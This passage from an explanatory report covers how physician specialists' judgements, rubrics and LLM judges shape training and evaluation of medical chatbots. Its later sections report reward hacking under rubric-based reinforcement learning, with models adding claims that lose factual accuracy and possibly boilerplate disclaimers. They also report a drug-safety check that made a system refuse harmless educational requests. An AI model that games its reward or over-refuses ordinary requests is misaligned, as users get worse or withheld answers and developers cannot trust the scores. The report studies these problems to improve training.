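The 2.4% means few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Their standard deviation in leniency was only about 6.6 percentage points. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points.

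The 81.8% includes variation that nobody disputed, so it is not a share of the disagreement alone. Some answers plainly met a criterion and others plainly didn't. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that about 60% of all the variation was disagreement between physicians. If so, differences in leniency would account for only about 4% of that disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no evidence that specialists agree more when they judge questions in their own field, but the test was weak. The data did not include physicians' specialties, so they inferred them from the questions each physician had graded. On average, only 42% of those questions fell in the inferred specialty, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. The rate of disagreement also varied little between fields. It was 20.8% for family medicine and 25.0% for eye medicine, for example,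 and no two specialties differed significantly after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

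Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may accept a dose range with a warning, while another wants the chatbot to ask for the weight first. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians may find it easier to agree that the chatbot should say so.

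The results for different groups of criteria fit this explanation. Physicians disagreed most about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%) and least about whether it hedged appropriately (19.2%). The lower disagreement about hedging is mildly encouraging for using specialists to help reduce confident errors.

### What more physicians would change

Replacing one qualified physician with another would probably do little to reduce disagreement on this kind of task. Asking several physicians about each case could help, depending on why they disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread the same borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Averaging several opinions would cancel out much of that inconsistency. It would not settle a dispute between physicians who firmly hold opposite views, though it would show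 a developer that they disagreed.

No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the share of disagreement due to individual physicians' inconsistency is unknown. Most cases (94%) had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority.

Contentious cases are hard to identify in advance, so a developer can't easily save money by getting second opinions only on those. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 at predicting disagreement, where 0.5 is chance.

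Adding missing facts to the questions would be cheaper than hiring more physicians, but most of the disagreement would remain, because the tags for uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Real patients also leave things out, and a model trained only on complete questions would have no training in asking for missing facts.

Experts also disagree outside HealthBench. MultiPref's experts disagreed on half of their comparisons, and when reviewing contracts, senior lawyers agreed with one another less than junior lawyers did.

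### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Specialists can also be persuaded to give up a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, nearly all of whom had finished specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

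Physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no control group that simply reconsidered its answers, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate useful trust from harmful trust. Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right:

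$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{physician wrong at first, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{physician right at first, AI wrong}}$$

Physicians in the study followed the AI 64.3% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 64.6% of the time when it was wrong. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Both figures changed sharply depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer.

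| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when they saw no support for it, but they gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time when they thought a citation supported the advice. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

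The drop from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The true figure with a supporting citation could be between 17% and 53%, still well below the range for decisions without one. The team also did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for another, so the citation may not have caused all of the change.

The result matters for RLHF because annotators often judge answers that include sources. Annotators may be easier to sway than these physicians, who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, because annotators usually compare two answers without first settling on their own. If specialists often prefer a wrong answer because its citations look relevant, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to answers with relevant-looking citations. Chanda and colleagues did not train a model on the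 physicians' judgements, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Models that outscore physicians

Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, models outscored physicians working unaided, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks based on conversations between clinicians and chatbots. The tasks cover consultations, documentation and medical research.

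GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on this test when running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for medical professionals. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians were specialists working on tasks in their own field, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

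The physicians' score of 43.7 is a share of the available points, as in *PRBench*. A physician who writes three correct sentences loses credit for every listed item they leave out, so the score doesn't mean that the physicians were wrong more than half the time. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, which is a reason for caution. But it deliberately included more of the conversations that its models found difficult, and about a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses. That selection should have favoured the physicians, if anyone.

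Physicians also wrote the criteria that the specialists' answers often failed to meet. A person can know what a complete answer needs and still forget part of it when writing one. On this evidence, a developer may get more from specialists by paying them to write criteria rather than model answers.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing answers from several models with answers written by other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physician-written ones on qualities that included accuracy and completeness, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI does not say whether the panel could tell which answers came from a model.

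Newer models have scored a little higher. LLM Reference's results page, *HealthBench Professional*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026. In November, *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 models, reported scores for five types of clinical work. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61 in each, so its overall score must also have been at least 61.

Small differences between scores mean little, because scores depend on how the test is run. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested a medical system built by their employer, TietAI. Its score rose from 52.2 to 58.5 when it received whole conversations instead of only the last message. A later version scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the LLM judge and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over physicians is larger than either effect, but GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead is smaller than both.

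### What a specialist's objection is worth

The dermatology experiment gives a rough idea of how much a specialist can add to a model that is better on average. The AI was right and the physician's first answer wrong in 171 of the 736 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48.

Using their judgement, the physicians were right 82.6% of the time. Copying every AI answer would have raised this to 87.5%, and taking the AI's advice only when it was right would have raised it to 94.0%. Their knowledge could therefore have added up to 6.5 points to the AI's accuracy, but they often couldn't tell when to rely on it instead of the AI. There is probably less room for improvement with a stronger model. The AI in this experiment used Llama 4 Scout, and the same system with GPT-5 got 93.0% of a larger set of questions right.

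A single specialist's objection is weak evidence against such a model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability *a*, and each specialist is right with probability *s*. If *n* specialists independently reject the model's answer, the odds that the model is right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^n$$

In the experiment, the AI was 87.5% accurate and physicians were 70.8% accurate. At those rates, the model would still be right 74% of the time when one physician disagreed with it, 54% when two did, and 33% when three did. A developer would therefore need about three specialists to agree before overruling the model, and more if they tend to make the same mistakes.

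Ordinary RLHF has no safeguard against an outdated view that most specialists in a field share, so training on their preferences could change a model's answer from right to wrong.

However, average accuracy can understate what a specialist knows about a particular problem. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that an early version of their system scored 74.3 on kidney medicine and 24.3 on eye medicine, and that 94% of the points it missed required specialist knowledge. An ophthalmologist's objection to that system would have deserved far more weight than a nephrologist's.

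Current models also perform unevenly across medical tasks. Among the ten models that ranked highest overall in *InclusionMed*, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients, but only 48.8 for safety and ethics, 47.0 for medical calculation and 42.2 for conditions that affect several body systems. Specialists' time is probably best spent on the three weaker areas.

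Specialists will have difficulty improving how models gather and clarify information. When *InclusionMed* grouped the criteria by what they assessed, most of the ten models did worst in this area. In the original HealthBench, physicians disagreed most about whether an answer had sought enough context, so the models may most need guidance on a skill that physicians judge least consistently.

### Disagreement and rare errors

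Specialists who disagree with each other may still catch errors that lay raters would miss. Two cardiologists may differ over whether an answer sounds urgent enough, but both would reject one that confused two heart drugs. A lay rater might accept both answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern follows from how they measured quality. Their data included no lay raters, so it can't show that specialists are no better than other people. In the *MedHalu* experiment, people with a health degree caught more errors than people without one.

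One can argue that rare, dangerous errors matter more than average scores. Suppose a rubric has 50 positive points available and deducts 10 for dangerous advice. An answer that earns 40 points but includes dangerous advice scores 60%, the same as a safe answer that earns 30. A rubric can also miss a made-up fact that its author did not anticipate.

Even a large number of test conversations can miss rare errors. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. If each conversation counted as one response, the remaining 0.4% would be about 28 responses. An error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have had an even chance of not appearing in the test, but it could harm many people once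 millions use the product.

This is a good reason to have specialists look specifically for dangerous errors, but a weaker reason to train on their general preferences, because *Preferred, Not Safer* found that practising clinicians' preferences were a poor guide to safety. Specialists also miss dangers. OpenAI's panel found more missed warning signs in physicians' answers than in GPT-5.5 Instant's.

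Safety checks also need limits. Cruz and Rey-Blanco added a check for dangerous combinations of drugs and conditions, such as giving the diarrhoea medicine loperamide to someone with a fever. When they applied it to every kind of task in a 50-task trial, the system's score fell by 13.8 points because it began refusing harmless educational requests that mentioned a drug. They then restricted the check to material that a patient or clinician might act on, such as prescriptions and discharge instructions.

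## Ways to make a few specialists' judgements go further

Correcting a drafted rubric should take a physician less time than writing one. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 111 physicians correct rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted for 7,034 medical questions. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five minutes and $2 per question.

### One rubric from draft to reward

The questions came from public collections of chatbot comparisons. Each comparison includes two answers and records which one an ordinary user or annotator preferred. Suppose one user asked whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The criteria below are invented, but the steps follow *ClinAlign*.

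1. Three physicians separately choose the better answer, and the majority decides.
2. GPT-5.1 reads the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, then drafts 7 to 20 criteria. One might be "Mentions side effects".
3. A physician reviews the draft. They might change that criterion to "Warns of a higher risk of bleeding" and add one about asking the prescriber first.
4. Another physician audits the changes. If the two disagree, the rubric goes back for another round. About 75% of rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three.
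5. The model in training writes eight answers, and an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, checks each one against the rubric. If there are ten criteria of equal weight, an answer that meets eight scores 0.8.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the answers that beat the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely.

Physicians' choices in the first step matched the original preferences only 60% to 64% of the time. But two physicians agreed with each other only about 70% of the time on average, since all three were unanimous on 55% of pairs and split two to one on the rest.

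Five minutes is also very little time for three choices, a correction and an audit. If the 632 hours covered all of that, each task took about a minute on average, whereas *ProMedical*'s physicians took about 30 minutes per judgement.

### What the corrections added

Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on different versions of the rubrics. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of HealthBench's more difficult conversations. The other columns show results from separate tests.

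| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical safety and ethics | Medical reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 | 50.5 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| Written from reusable principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 | 51.0 |
| Same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 | 61.3 |

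The uncorrected drafts of the rubrics raised the score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2% to 21.2%, and the physicians' corrections added only another 1.7 points, bringing it to 22.9%. The corrections mattered more on the full HealthBench and on medical reasoning, where the drafts had made no difference. Even the drafts reflected the physicians' choice between the two answers, so these results don't show what GPT-5.1 could do without any physicians.

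The safety score was 3.6 points lower with the edits than without them, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The score therefore doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that the edits made the model more consistent on safety.

The jump in creative writing is the oddest result, because the model can't have learned much about fiction from medical rubrics. Some of the improvement must be in general habits, such as following instructions and organising an answer, which would also raise a HealthBench score. The team did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the model made fewer confident errors.

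### Criteria that work for many questions

Physicians often made the same kind of correction to different rubrics. Lyu and colleagues used software to group similar criteria, had GPT-5.1 summarize each group, and asked physicians to edit the summaries into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle, for example, is that if a question can't be settled without an examination, the response should say so and avoid a definitive diagnosis.

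GPT-5.1 can then find the principles that fit a new question and turn them into criteria without a physician's help. The team used this method to add the 16,872 extra questions in the table's last row. Training a larger Qwen model in the same way raised its score on HealthBench Hard from 15.0% to 33.4%, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 31.6%.

This is largely AI feedback, since language models both write the criteria and grade the answers. Physicians decide what matters in general but never see the new questions. If GPT-5.1 classified an emergency as routine, the model being trained would learn from the wrong criteria, and no physician would catch the error. The LLM judge may also share lay raters' preferences, as GPT-4 did in dietetics and mental health.

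Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, went further and used only 29 criteria. They began with physicians' criteria for the part of HealthBench that covers tasks such as writing up clinical notes. Software grouped the criteria by meaning, and experts refined the groups and chose one general criterion for each. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95%.

For each question, a language model rates every criterion's relevance from 1 to 5 and drops those with low ratings, leaving an average of 11.5 of the 29 criteria. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on the clinical data tasks with the relevant criteria, but 0.051 with all 29.

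The experts needed only a few weeks, but they built on criteria that 262 physicians had taken 11 months to produce. A field without such criteria would have to pay for them first. In law, the rubrics from *PRBench* and *LEXRUBRIC* could be a starting point.

Two of the 29 criteria target confident error directly. One forbids inventing clinical information the user did not report. The other fails an answer that is definitive when important information is missing. In one example, a user asked for a clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The original Qwen3-32B suggested examination findings the user had not mentioned, including a bulging eardrum. After training, the model included only what the user had reported.

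A judge can catch that kind of invention by comparing the note with the user's message. It can't check a drug dose that way, so a criterion requiring factual accuracy depends on the judge's own knowledge. Putting the relevant criteria in GPT-5's instructions, without any training, raised its score for awareness of context from 0.225 to 0.497, but its accuracy score only from 0.644 to 0.686.

The reward also gives every criterion equal weight. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each listed fault, and the total is divided by the number of criteria. A point for neat headings can therefore cancel the point lost for harmful advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect severity, and that a model could learn to add standard disclaimers without improving its advice.

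### Choosing which items a specialist sees

A developer can also save specialists' time by giving them only the items where their judgement is most likely to matter. Miranda and colleagues proposed a way to choose those items in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if people labelled some comparisons and a language model labelled the rest, then looked for the split with the best predicted result. The chosen mixture produced better reward models than either source alone, but the team tested this on general chatbot questions, not clinical or legal ones.

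*ClinAlign* had three physicians judge every pair. Asking the third only when the first two disagreed, as *ProMedical* did, would have given the same majority choices with 23% fewer judgements.

Neither approach is much help with errors that everyone believes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers contain an error that an LLM judge misses, and specialists have time to check 1,000 answers. If the developer chooses them at random, the specialists will see about 50 of the errors. Choosing answers on which several LLM judges disagree could find more, but if all the judges accept the same wrong dose, no specialist will see it. A developer should therefore keep some of the specialists' time for a random sample, to at least estimate how often the selection misses errors.

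### Weighting annotators by estimated skill

If a project already has labels from annotators of mixed ability, it can give more weight to the better ones. The method in *REALM* estimates each annotator's skill while the model trains, without any reference answers. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. With *K* possible labels and a skill of β between 0 and 1, the probability that an annotator gives a particular label is

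$$P(\text{label}) = \beta\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

If there are three possible labels and the model gives one of them a 5% chance of being right, the formula gives a 7.8% probability that an annotator with a skill of 0.9 will choose it. For an annotator with a skill of 0.1, the probability is 30.5%, because someone who mostly guesses will often pick unlikely labels. More surprising labels have a stronger effect in training, so if both annotators choose this label, the skilled annotator's choice affects the model's prediction about 35 times as strongly as the other's.

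The method's largest gain with real annotators was in training a model to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. With one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7% under ordinary training to 92.4%. The researchers had chosen the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, which made the group unusually uneven and so favoured the method. Across three datasets with uneven annotators, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On another dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, it made almost no difference.

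None of the tests used clinical or legal work. The closest was a simulation with questions about biomedical research, in which one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. In a version where the two poor annotators usually chose the same wrong answer, the largest model still reached 58.9% accuracy with the method, compared with 36.0% without it.

That is impressive, because most labels were wrong, many in the same way. The model probably managed it by relying on its earlier training, which would also explain why larger models generally gained more. But a model trained on outdated information about a drug could classify a specialist who corrects it as unreliable.

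The method is also a poor fit for preference pairs because it estimates skill poorly when there are only two options. On one such dataset, it gave annotators who were right 90% of the time a skill score of only 0.28. In its basic form, it gives each person one skill score across all questions, so a cardiologist's labels would count as much for rashes as for heart failure. A version with a separate score for each task could avoid this if the developer first sorted the questions by field. The published tests measured accuracy rather than calibration.

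### Why a list of expected points misses unexpected falsehoods

Most rubric rewards measure only the weighted share of the expected points that an answer contains. An answer that meets all ten of a rubric's criteria scores 1. If it also recommends a drug that the patient is allergic to, it still scores 1, unless the rubric's author thought to forbid that drug.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward to recall without precision. A radiology classifier that flagged every scan would have perfect recall, and a chatbot that mentioned every possible treatment would score well on a rubric. Rubric writers can add criteria for things an answer must not contain, but only for mistakes they foresee. In RubricHub, a widely used training collection, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent. The instructions for *ClinAlign*'s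 drafts also specified criteria in "positive, additive form".

A model trained with rubrics can learn to add more claims, since each one might meet another criterion and a false one usually loses no points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Its answers became more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Strong LLM judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they judged the answers as a whole.

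A weaker grader made the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, it often credited two-part criteria when the answer met only one part. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges without the rubrics preferred the original model, so better grading did not make up for what the rubrics left out.

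### How often planted errors leave the score unchanged

Language models had written RubricHub's criteria, so physicians' rubrics might have done better. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They used HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics come from physicians, and LiveMedBench, whose rubrics are generated automatically for cases from online medical forums.

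Researchers collected answers from o3 and had another model plant one error in each, choosing from 13 types. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the model replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assessed 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of reviews, the reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

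An LLM judge scored both versions against the same rubric.

| Test | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

More than half of the planted errors left the HealthBench score unchanged, and nearly nine in ten did so on HealthBench Professional. Having physicians write the criteria was clearly not enough to catch these errors. HealthBench Professional probably missed the largest share because it had only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

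Some types of error were much easier to catch than others. These are the HealthBench results for seven of the 13 types:

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
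| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Unwarranted confidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

A physician writing a rubric about chest pain will naturally require advice to seek urgent care, but can't list every wrong dose a model might give for every drug it might mention. Yet wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the reviewers unanimously considered important.

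Of these errors, unwarranted confidence is the closest to confident error. It changed the score in only about a quarter of cases, and some of those changes favoured the overconfident answer. On HealthBench Professional, it did not change the score in 94% of cases. The samples were small (73 and 48 pairs), but neither rubric set distinguished the overconfident answers from the originals better than chance.

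This makes the gains from *ClinAlign* and *Health-SCORE* harder to interpret. Both teams judged their models largely by HealthBench scores, which a model could raise considerably without becoming less overconfident. *Health-SCORE*'s criterion against definitive answers creates an incentive to hedge, but HealthBench is a poor test of whether it worked.

Planting errors is a somewhat artificial test, since real mistakes may come several at a time. Nobody had verified that o3's original answers were correct, either. Farrow and colleagues also did not train a model, so their results show that a rubric reward would often fail to penalize these errors, but not that training makes them more common. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that it does, though physicians did not write its rubrics.

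### Checking the rest of the answer

More specific criteria help when they name the fact that an answer might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues used an existing set of true and false medical answers and found that highly specific rubrics ranked the true answer above the false one more reliably than general rubrics did. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, the score for separating the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, where 0.5 is chance.

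They also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. On a sample of HealthBench answers, this caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the judge had been told exactly what to look for, and it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

A more flexible method used a program to split each answer into claims and look each one up online. Farrow and colleagues tested it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of them, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, and a specialist could check by reading only the flagged claims instead of whole answers.

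Ryu and colleagues put a similar check into the reward. A language model judges whether each sentence of an answer is both necessary and factually correct, and the share that pass is the answer's precision. The reward combines this with the rubric score, much as F1 combines precision and recall. In a test on HealthBench questions, GPT-5.4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's answers 22.1% of the time when training used rubric scores alone, and 74.1% of the time when it used the combined reward. No physicians judged the answers, and the check can catch only errors that the grading model recognises.

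The combined reward also depends on the proportion of bad sentences rather than the harm they could do. If an answer meets every criterion but one of its 12 sentences recommends a fatal dose, its precision is 92%. With equal weight on precision and the rubric score, its reward is 0.96. A developer would need to add a much heavier penalty for dangerous errors, like the one *ProMedical* used for safety violations, and specialists could decide which errors should receive it.
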